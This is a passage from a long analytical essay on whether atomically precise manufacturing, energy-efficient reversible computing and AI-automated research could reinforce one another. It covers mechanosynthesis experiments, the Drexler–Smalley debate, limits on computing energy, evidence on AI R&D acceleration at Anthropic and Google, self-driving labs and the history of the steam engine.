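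This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and they added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so the whole sequence should work about 70 percent of the time.

Preparing the site matters a lot. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues got the same tool to leave its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool to remove silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the fragment more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, instead of 4 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and when one operation left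 a stray atom on the surface, they could pick it up with another.

Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. To build a part with 10,000 placements perfectly nine times in ten, a machine would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, unless it could find and repair its mistakes. The gap in speed is even larger. Each placement uses up a tool molecule and requires several images. Even if a placement took only a minute, it would be 60 million times slower than the target in *Nanosystems*.

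### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he argued that a molecular assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms near a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that nobody had proposed an assembler with fingers to grip individual atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them too. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms were already held in place by their bonds. Smalley took this as an admission that an assembler would need something like an enzyme. He replied that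 known enzymes work in water, and that no living thing makes a silicon crystal or steel.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would replace the solvent and the random motion, and keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most side reactions. He expected a million or more steps a second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. Smalley replied that a reaction has to follow a particular path through the positions of many atoms, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions can't steer it along that path. He thought pushing two molecules together would produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

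The Ottawa experiments settle part of this. Precise chemistry of this kind doesn't need a liquid, because the carbon pairs go where the researchers push them in a vacuum. Smalley was partly right about unwanted reactions, since the tool failed to leave its carbon on bare silicon nearly half the time. The researchers solved that by changing the surface and the tool, as Drexler had said a designer should. But only a few reactions work so far: adding a pair of carbon atoms, extending an existing pair, and removing a hydrogen or silicon atom.

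### Heat, stiffness and diamond

A nanofactory at room temperature would also have to work despite the thermal motion of its parts. A part typically strays from its place by √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the part's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a part strays by about 0.02 nanometres, well within Drexler's target. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, it strays by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond. Cooling from room temperature to 4 kelvin reduces the distance almost ninefold, so thermal motion was a much smaller problem in the Ottawa experiments.

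This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials, which are among the stiffest known. The physicist Richard Jones thinks this approach is poorly suited to nanoscale conditions, and that designers would do better to use the shaking, as living cells do. Critics have also warned that the surface of a tiny piece of diamond would rearrange itself into graphite. A reply in the online discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* gives the counterexample of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen around the outside, which can melt at 270 degrees Celsius and crystallise again without turning into graphite. This answers the criticism well for finished parts, but less well for half-built ones, whose surfaces have reactive atoms with no hydrogen on them.

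Attempts to build with diamond did not get far. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. They designed a tool with germanium atoms that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In an early simulation, the tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

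The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond for ten months and got a few blurry images. Researchers can restore a damaged microscope tip on silicon by pressing it gently into the surface, but when working on diamond they have to move the tip to a separate metal sample and back each time. The team switched to silicon, and the collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s.

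It is no longer reasonable to call this line of research dead, as it was for about a decade. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the Ottawa papers, and *Mechanosynthesis*, a summary of that work, traces it to their earlier theory. A tool that uses germanium to hold a pair of carbon atoms now works on silicon, but nobody has shown that it would work on diamond. In their own list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, the proponents say that a great many problems remain before anyone can demonstrate that the idea is feasible.

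Some defenders reply that diamond isn't essential. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that there are too many possible designs for the failure of one to rule out the rest, and that engineered organisms or self-copying robot factories would change the world about as much. That may be true of manufacturing in general, but it doesn't help much with computing. A robot factory would still make ordinary chips, and one commenter on the essay notes that biology offers no obvious way to make a processor.

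Another commenter points out that the loop might need some of its own output to get started. Even a very capable AI might be unable to design a nanofactory on the computers available at the time, and it would then have to wait years for people or robots to build more computers by ordinary means.

### What the reviewers concluded

Two outside groups have tried to judge the proposal, and neither reached a verdict. Congress requested the earlier review, which the National Research Council published as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or energy efficiency of such factories. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, a favorable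 comparison given that a rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years later. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

The committee also roughly estimated that ordinary chipmaking would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the narrowest features kept halving every five years. The narrowest lines were 90 nanometres wide in 2006 and are about 10 to 12 nanometres today. They have therefore halved roughly three times in 20 years, which puts chipmakers about one halving behind that schedule.

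In 2015 Open Philanthropy interviewed five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. Most found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, but they disagreed about why it was taking so long. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about feasibility and about which path to take, while Jones thought the science was simply very hard. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another proponent, said it might take a decade with substantial investment and an agreed plan. The others expected it to take longer. The decade has passed without that investment or plan, so Drexler and Phoenix's forecast has not been properly tested.

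### The protein route

Drexler has always preferred to start with proteins. Cells already use proteins as motors, pumps and cables, and make them with the ribosome, a programmable molecular machine. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory synthesiser takes two and a half minutes for each one, which makes the ribosome about 300 times faster.

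GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a version of the same 2015 investigation, describes the machine Drexler had in mind. It would be a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in solution. Light-controlled stepper motors would move its head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover reactive sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach. Such a printer would be too soft to position small molecules directly, so people would use it to make stiffer machines, then use those to make even stiffer ones.

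For decades the obstacle was that people couldn't design proteins well. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed this obstacle, and he has good evidence. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts how a chain of amino acids will fold, and newer programs generate chains that fold into a chosen shape. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to this work, and in 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch that break a common type of chemical bond. AI protein design is the clearest case so far of automated research helping atomically precise manufacturing.

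Drexler concedes that several generations of materials and devices lie between protein engineering and a nanofactory. Jones particularly doubts the step from soft machines to hard ones, and AlphaFold doesn't help with that. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage, so the speed of progress would depend on AI. This is plausible for proteins, because a laboratory can make a new one in weeks, but less convincing for stiff machinery. Moriarty's team lost ten months to a damaged tip and a difficult surface, and a better design program would not have prevented that delay.

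Researchers have made moving parts from biological molecules. In 2022 Baker's group reported protein axles and rotors that assemble themselves, and a group in Munich reported a DNA motor that turns in an alternating electric field. These devices work in water and don't build anything.

Most physicists who work with single atoms are pursuing quantum technology rather than atomically precise manufacturing. A roadmap for their field by Phark (2025) and many co-authors describes the control of individual electric charges and spins for that purpose. Funding for this research pays for better microscopes and keeps skilled people in the field, but a quantum device with a few well-placed atoms doesn't require a machine that can place trillions.

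| | Built | Only simulated or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Placing atoms | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms, chains of four, about ten silicon atoms removed in sequence | Building solid diamond |
| Moving parts | Protein and DNA rotors in water | Stiff bearings, gears and motors |
| Computing | Single phosphorus atoms placed in silicon | Molecular transistors and mechanical logic |
| Whole factories | None, apart from living cells | Nanofactories |

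No item has moved from the right-hand column to the left-hand one since 1992. The left-hand column has grown faster in the past two years than in the decade before, though from a very low level. On this evidence, a nanofactory within ten years would be very surprising, unless automated research improves laboratory work as much as it has improved protein design.

### How much energy a computation needs

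Most of the computing that atomically precise manufacturing could supply would come from using less energy per operation. Cheaper chips alone would help less, because they would still need electricity. Works in Progress cites an estimate that advanced transistors cost $10 billion a kilogram, while silicon costs under $2. But a chip that draws 2 kilowatts for five years uses about $7,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the best AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If these chips were free but no more efficient, computing would become only several times cheaper.

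Physics limits how efficient ordinary computers can be. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information turns at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains this with a ball that can be on either side of a box. To reset the box, a spring pushes the ball to the same side wherever it started. The ball's final position then gives no information about where it was before, and the spring's work ends up as heat.

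The best chips are far from this limit. Nvidia rates Rubin, one of the most efficient AI chips of 2026, at 50 million billion four-bit operations a second, and it draws roughly 2 kilowatts. That is 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule at best, or 4 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 14 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But a four-bit multiplication takes something like 100 logic gates, so if each gate erases a bit, the gap is about 140,000-fold.

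Conventional silicon chips can close some of the gap. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the energy that transistors, wires and leakage would use in the best possible chip of this kind. They estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 190 times Rubin's efficiency.

Smaller conventional switches would not improve much on that. To avoid errors, a signal has to carry much more energy than the random thermal motion around it, and conventional logic dissipates that energy every time it switches. With a safe margin of about 60 kT per gate, 100 gates would use 2.5 × 10^-17 joules, which is only about nine times better than the estimated maximum for silicon.

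The much larger gains come from reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy in each signal. Drexler's version, "rod logic", is mechanical. Sliding rods carry knobs that block one another or let one another pass, and each rod's position represents a one or a zero. The machine pushes the rods in, copies the answer, then draws the rods back in reverse order, which returns most of the energy to the drive. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, this would reduce the energy loss from about 0.7 kT to about 0.003 kT per gate per cycle.

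Assuming 100 gates per operation throughout, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Type of computer | Four-bit operations per joule | Gain over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, at its rated peak | 2.5 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Best possible conventional silicon | 4.7 × 10^15 | 190 |
| Atomically precise switches, conventional logic | 4 × 10^16 | 1,600 |
| One bit erased per gate at Landauer's limit | 3.4 × 10^18 | 140,000 |
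| Rod logic at the *Nanosystems* target | 10^19 | 400,000 |
| Rod logic at 0.003 kT per gate | 8 × 10^20 | 32 million |

The possible gain is therefore between three and seven and a half orders of magnitude. Efficient processors today carry out roughly 10^10 to 10^11 instructions per joule. Drexler's figure for whole computers, 10^16 instructions per joule, would be a gain of 100,000 to a million, which agrees fairly well with that range. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Merkle has suggested that nearly reversible operation could add at least another factor of 100.

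The figures in the last two rows come from calculations. A real machine would also use energy for memory and moving data, which already take up much of the power in AI chips. It would need spare parts too, because a single cosmic ray can knock an atom out of place and break a gate. Keeping three copies of every part would reduce the computing supplied by about half an order of magnitude.

### Getting the heat out

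Even very efficient gates produce a lot of heat when packed tightly together. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the heat from rod logic at about 10^12 watts per cubic metre at a billion cycles a second, or a million watts per cubic centimetre. *Nanosystems* proposes removing a tenth of that, 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, with coolant in channels that branch like blood vessels, but nobody has built anything like this. If the coolant were water that warmed by 50 degrees, about half a litre would have to flow through each cubic centimetre every second.

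If the cooling worked, a designer could either fill only a tenth of the cube with logic or run all of it more slowly. Slowing down is better when the heat comes mainly from drag, because the power then falls with the square of the speed. At about a third of full speed, the cube would produce a tenth of the heat and do a third of the work. Drexler sets a more cautious target of 10^21 instructions a second from 100 kilowatts. Today's processors would need 10 to 100 gigawatts to match that rate.

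The same trade-off is much starker in a recent design for an electronic switch. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor* (Merkle, Freitas and Allis, 2025) describes a transistor of 7,694 carbon and hydrogen atoms, which has been tested only in simulations. A sugar cube could hold 10^18 of them. If they all switched at their full speed, 10 trillion times a second, the cube would release about 10 trillion watts, equal to the energy of the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds. Merkle and his colleagues instead propose a cube that uses 10 watts and performs 10^25 switching operations a second.

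That is 10 million operations a second for each transistor, a millionth of its full speed. Because power falls with the square of speed, each transistor would use a trillionth of the power. Each operation would then use 10^-24 joules, nearly 3,000 times less than Landauer's limit for erasing a bit, so the cube would have to be a reversible computer. If each operation used as much energy as it does at full speed, 10 watts would support only a millionth as many operations.

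Cheap manufacturing would therefore help reversible computers in a way it wouldn't help ordinary ones. Four times as many devices running at half the speed use the same power and do twice the work. If a nanofactory could make devices for almost nothing, designers could keep adding devices and slowing them down until the energy lost in storing and erasing data exceeded the energy lost to drag. Because each device would be slow, such a computer would be better at many separate tasks than at the single fast train of thought in Drexler's 1986 scenario.

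For a whole data centre, the electricity supply would matter more than the plumbing inside each cube. One gigawatt would run 10,000 of Drexler's cubes, with a total volume of ten litres. They could be spread around a building, each with its own water supply. At the most optimistic efficiency in the table, one gigawatt would supply 32 million times as much computing as it does with Rubin chips. A billion times as much would take about 30 gigawatts.

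## How far has research been automated, and has it sped up progress?

Of the three technologies, automated research has advanced fastest in the past two years. AI now writes most of the code at several leading AI companies, and at one of them, Anthropic, models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. The evidence from other companies is mixed. Laboratories that run physical experiments have also automated a good deal of their work, but their speed still depends mainly on how long the chemical and biological processes take.

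### Tasks, research speed and progress

Claims about automated research often mix up three measures: the share of tasks that machines do, the speed of the research, and the speed at which the technology improves. A feedback loop depends on the third, which may barely change even when machines do most of the tasks.

Suppose machines take over 80 percent of a team's tasks, mostly short ones that used to fill 40 of every 100 hours. Those tasks now take 4 hours, including the time people spend checking the results. The remaining tasks still take 60 hours, so the work takes 64 hours instead of 100 and goes 1.56 times as fast. Even if the automated tasks took no time at all, the work would go only 1.67 times as fast.

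Extra research effort also brings less than proportional gains. With the exponent of 0.6 used earlier as an illustration, research at 1.56 times the speed improves software 1.31 times as fast. But AI also improves because companies buy more computers every year. If software and computers each contribute half of the progress, AI as a whole improves only 1.15 times as fast.

| Measure | Value in the example |
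|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do | 80 percent |
| Speed of research work | 1.56 times |
| Speed of software progress | 1.31 times |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.15 times |

### What would count as evidence

The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 describes a loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. Without human intervention, this would be recursive self-improvement. For now, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

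Evidence that the loop works must show both that AI is doing more of the research and that better AI arrives sooner as a result. A count of AI-written code bears only on the first. Testing the second requires measuring the pace of progress and separating the effect of AI labour from that of extra computers and staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that governments require companies to report the relevant figures, including the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI.

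Most published figures measure tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

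OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent on code that runs finished models.

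OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each person is getting about 1.67 times as much done. Yet Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter from AISI to the prime minister, says the average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six working days' worth of agent work every day. If both figures are roughly right, most of that agent work is worth much less to a team than the same hours from a colleague. But the survey question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up their colleagues.

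### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The best evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

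The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Without the latest of these, it was about 1.7, according to Zvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length. METR's overall judgement is less precise than the confidence interval. Its researchers think Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

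METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, partly because its researchers are confident that Anthropic did not start scaling up training compute any faster. They also found staff interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. But they think other causes played a large role in late 2025. The public report also describes no comparison group of Anthropic researchers who worked without AI.

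The staff reports are weak evidence. In informal polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's own 2025 trial had also shown how wrong such self-reports can be. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. AI made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

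Models have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do seem to speed programmers up, but that its trial had become unreliable because many participants no longer wanted to work without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material.

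Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. The article also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The 1.9 figure is easier to trust than the attribution to AI, because it comes from benchmark scores rather than people's impressions of their own productivity.

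### How much faster would research have to be?

If capabilities are improving 1.9 times as fast, the research behind them has probably sped up by more than that, because AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data. Linch (2026) gives this explanation in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, an essay that argues for slowing AI development. Linch also cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, that research at Anthropic is going about ten times as fast.

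Working backwards through the earlier example gives a similar answer. If AI labour caused the whole increase to 1.9, and computing kept contributing what it used to, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast and research would have to go about 5.6 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.6, research would have to go 7.8 times as fast. If AI caused 60 percent of the acceleration, still a majority, research would have to go only about 3.4 times as fast. METR's finding is compatible with all three research speeds.

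Anthropic's statement from August is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. In the example, doubling the speed of research makes AI as a whole improve only 26 percent faster. Either Anthropic was too cautious, or its models became far more useful by October, or much of the acceleration had other causes. Anthropic may also have meant the pace of progress rather than research, which would remove most of the conflict.

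A speed-up in research labour, strictly defined, is also more demanding than people answering a survey may realise. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. In April 2026, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving a fourfold speed-up in this sense. That makes a twelvefold speed-up in October hard to believe, even with better models.

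### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. But only 11.9 percent of code changes in September went through with minimal human involvement. People had to steer the rest or contribute to them directly.

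Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed mainly to more computing and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October. METR also saw a jump in capability, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic.

About a month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed by AI's contribution, telling the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so the company's practices may have changed. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If diminishing returns would otherwise have slowed progress, AI could be a major reason why it continued at a steady rate. The October report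 deserves more weight, though, because it rests on measurements and Mathur mentions none behind Kavukcuoglu's claim.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement may be real, because Anthropic and Google have different models, staff and computing resources, and Anthropic may delegate more of its research to AI. The choice of baseline matters too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Epoch AI finds that they have been improving about two to three times as fast as other models.

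Suppose an index rises at 10 points a year for the first 8 months of a 20-month baseline and at 15 points a year for the other 12, an average of 13 points a year. If it then rises at 25 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast as the baseline average, 1.7 times as fast as in the last 12 months of the baseline, and 2.5 times as fast as in the first 8.

Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the measure. Three of the measures that Epoch AI examined showed acceleration, but a fourth, built from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed none. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview came from tuning the model to the company's internal benchmarks, or from using more computing than usual. METR's access to Anthropic's training data makes the computing explanation less likely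 for the past year as a whole, but a single larger model could still make a short trend look steeper.

The clearest test would track how much computing a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of ability, on benchmarks it had not used in training, and compare teams that use AI to different degrees. No company has published such a test. The evidence so far supports a real speed-up at Anthropic, probably due in large part to AI, but nobody has shown that the whole industry has sped up as much.

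### How a self-driving laboratory works

In chemistry and biology, testing an idea also requires mixing ingredients. In a self-driving laboratory, such as Berkeley's A-Lab, machines run the whole experimental cycle, and a program uses each result to choose the next experiment.

Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model estimates how well each untested recipe will perform and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then picks recipes that are likely to perform well, along with some whose results are very uncertain, because those could turn out to be better. People mixing chemicals by hand can use the same method, but robots can run many more rounds.

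*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) collected published comparisons of such methods with simpler ones, like choosing recipes at random. The simpler method typically needed six times as many experiments to reach the same performance. That is a useful gain, but it is measured in experiments rather than days, and an expert would usually do better than random choice.

Robots can also collect more data per hour. At North Carolina State University, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) made tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots in liquid flowing through a narrow channel. Earlier flow systems let each reaction settle before measuring it, which could take up to an hour. The new one changed the mixture continuously and took a measurement every half second, so it collected at least ten times as much data in the same time.

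### Results in materials, enzymes and antibodies

At MIT, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a system called CRESt to look for a fuel-cell catalyst. It explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months, or nearly 40 a day. The best catalyst combined eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Much of that gain came from using less palladium, which is very expensive.

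The OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks experiment, reported in February 2026, was larger. The AI model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells, and the robots tested them on 580 plates. The cost of making the protein fell by about 40 percent, from $698 a gram with the best published method to $422. The companies tried only one protein, which is easy to measure because it fluoresces, so other proteins may not benefit as much.

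Singh and colleagues (2025), at the University of Illinois, automated the engineering of enzymes. In four weeks, their system improved one enzyme's activity 16-fold and another's 26-fold at neutral pH, where that enzyme normally works poorly. It tested fewer than 500 variants of each, so the gains came from choosing good variants to test.

Better predictions can also reduce the number of tests needed, even without much lab automation. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs attached to their target, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computational methods. Half of the targets had at least one design that attached. This is only an early step in developing a drug, and most antibodies that get this far still fail.

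### Disputed discoveries

A fast laboratory also produces mistakes quickly, and Berkeley's A-Lab is the best-known example. In 2023 its researchers reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The dispute was mainly about how the atoms were arranged. The predictions assumed that each element would occupy its own positions in the crystal. In practice, similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a material that chemists already know. The two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software did not reliably tell them apart. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened in about two thirds of the claimed successes. The A-Lab did demonstrate automated synthesis, since its robots made compounds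 without human help, but the automatic check of those compounds was its weak point.

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that it had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of progress in materials science.

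*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) seemed to measure the effect of AI on the whole process from research to products, but in May 2025 MIT, where the work was done, said it had no confidence in the data. The paper had claimed that scientists at a large company who used AI discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. Economists had cited it widely, partly because few other studies tried to measure effects beyond the laboratory.

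### Which stage takes the time

In most of these laboratories, physical steps take far longer than choosing the next experiment. The Illinois system needed about a week per round because it had to build DNA, grow cells and test the enzymes. The A-Lab tried only about 21 recipes a day because its powders had to bake for hours. Faster AI would hardly shorten this physical work.

Later stages usually take longer still. If finding a promising antibody takes one year of a ten-year drug project, finding it in two weeks shortens the project to about nine years, making it only 1.1 times as fast. Chan and colleagues note that even if AI surpassed people at every kind of thinking, experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation could all hold back progress.

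Atomically precise manufacturing also has a slow step, which is placing atoms one at a time. Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a program to move silver atoms across a silver surface with a scanning probe microscope, and it arranged 42 of them into a pattern without human help. Sliding an atom sideways is much easier than bonding a fragment to a chosen site, which the Ottawa researchers do. Automation could keep a microscope working through the night, and a laboratory could run ten at once, but each would still place only one atom at a time.

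## Did earlier technologies feed on one another in this way?

Several earlier technologies did feed on one another. Steam engines helped people produce the coal and iron for more steam engines, machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, and engineers design new chips on computers that contain older ones. DNA sequencing had a smaller loop. Some of these technologies improved in short bursts and others steadily for decades, but none kept accelerating. People always had to supply new ideas, money or equipment from outside the loop.

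### Steam, coal and iron

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine, which let miners dig deeper. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. *The Triumvirate* (2021) describes how steam engines, coal and iron came to support one another. Engines drained and ventilated the mines, ironworks used the coal to smelt iron while other engines worked the bellows, and some of the iron went into new engines. Ironworks could use coal this way because Abraham Darby had smelted iron in 1709 with coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities.

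The early engines wasted nearly all their fuel, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts the efficiency of Newcomen's engine at 0.5 percent. It burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), so it was practical only at coal mines, where it could burn pieces too small to sell.

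In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton worked out the performance of 15 engines at Newcastle. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* gives the average as 5.59 million pounds lifted one foot for each bushel of coal, with the best engine doing more than twice as well as the worst. If a bushel weighed 84 pounds, that is about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Smeaton built a model engine to experiment on, then improved the seals and valves. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), Smeaton's 1775 engine for a mine in Cornwall produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from the two engines it replaced combined. It burned roughly 60 percent as much coal as they had, so it needed about half as much for each unit of power.

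James Watt did better still by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. When Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines in about 1778, he found that they did twice as much work per bushel as his own.

| Date | Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's first engines | 45 pounds | 0.4–0.5% |
| 1769 | Average engine at Newcastle | 30 pounds | 0.7% |
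| 1772 | Smeaton's improved engine | 17.6 pounds | 1.1% |
| 1778 | Watt's engine | 9 pounds | 2% |
| 1840s | Good Cornish pumping engine | 3 pounds | 7% |

Watt's engine depended on better metalworking. A Newcomen engine could work with a badly shaped cylinder because a layer of water on top of the piston sealed the gaps. Watt's cylinder had to stay hot, so he couldn't seal it with cold water and needed a piston that fit closely, but the cylinders he could get in the 1760s leaked. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way to bore cannon, and he soon built a mill that could bore engine cylinders too. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that one 50-inch cylinder was off by no more than the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre, at any point. According to a Macmillan history textbook, Wilkinson's precision parts helped Watt create an effective vacuum.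 In 1776 one of the first engines that Boulton and Watt sold went to Wilkinson, to blow air into his furnace.

So a better tool for working iron led to a better engine, which helped to make more iron, all within about two years. The other links took much longer. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) explains that until the 1780s people used steam engines almost only to pump water, and that any engine driving machinery usually did so by lifting water to turn a waterwheel. Railways joined the loop later still. Engineers developed the locomotive in the 1810s and 1820s, a century after Newcomen's engine, almost entirely at collieries near Newcastle that had to get their coal to the River Tyne, according to *The Rail Revolution* (2022).

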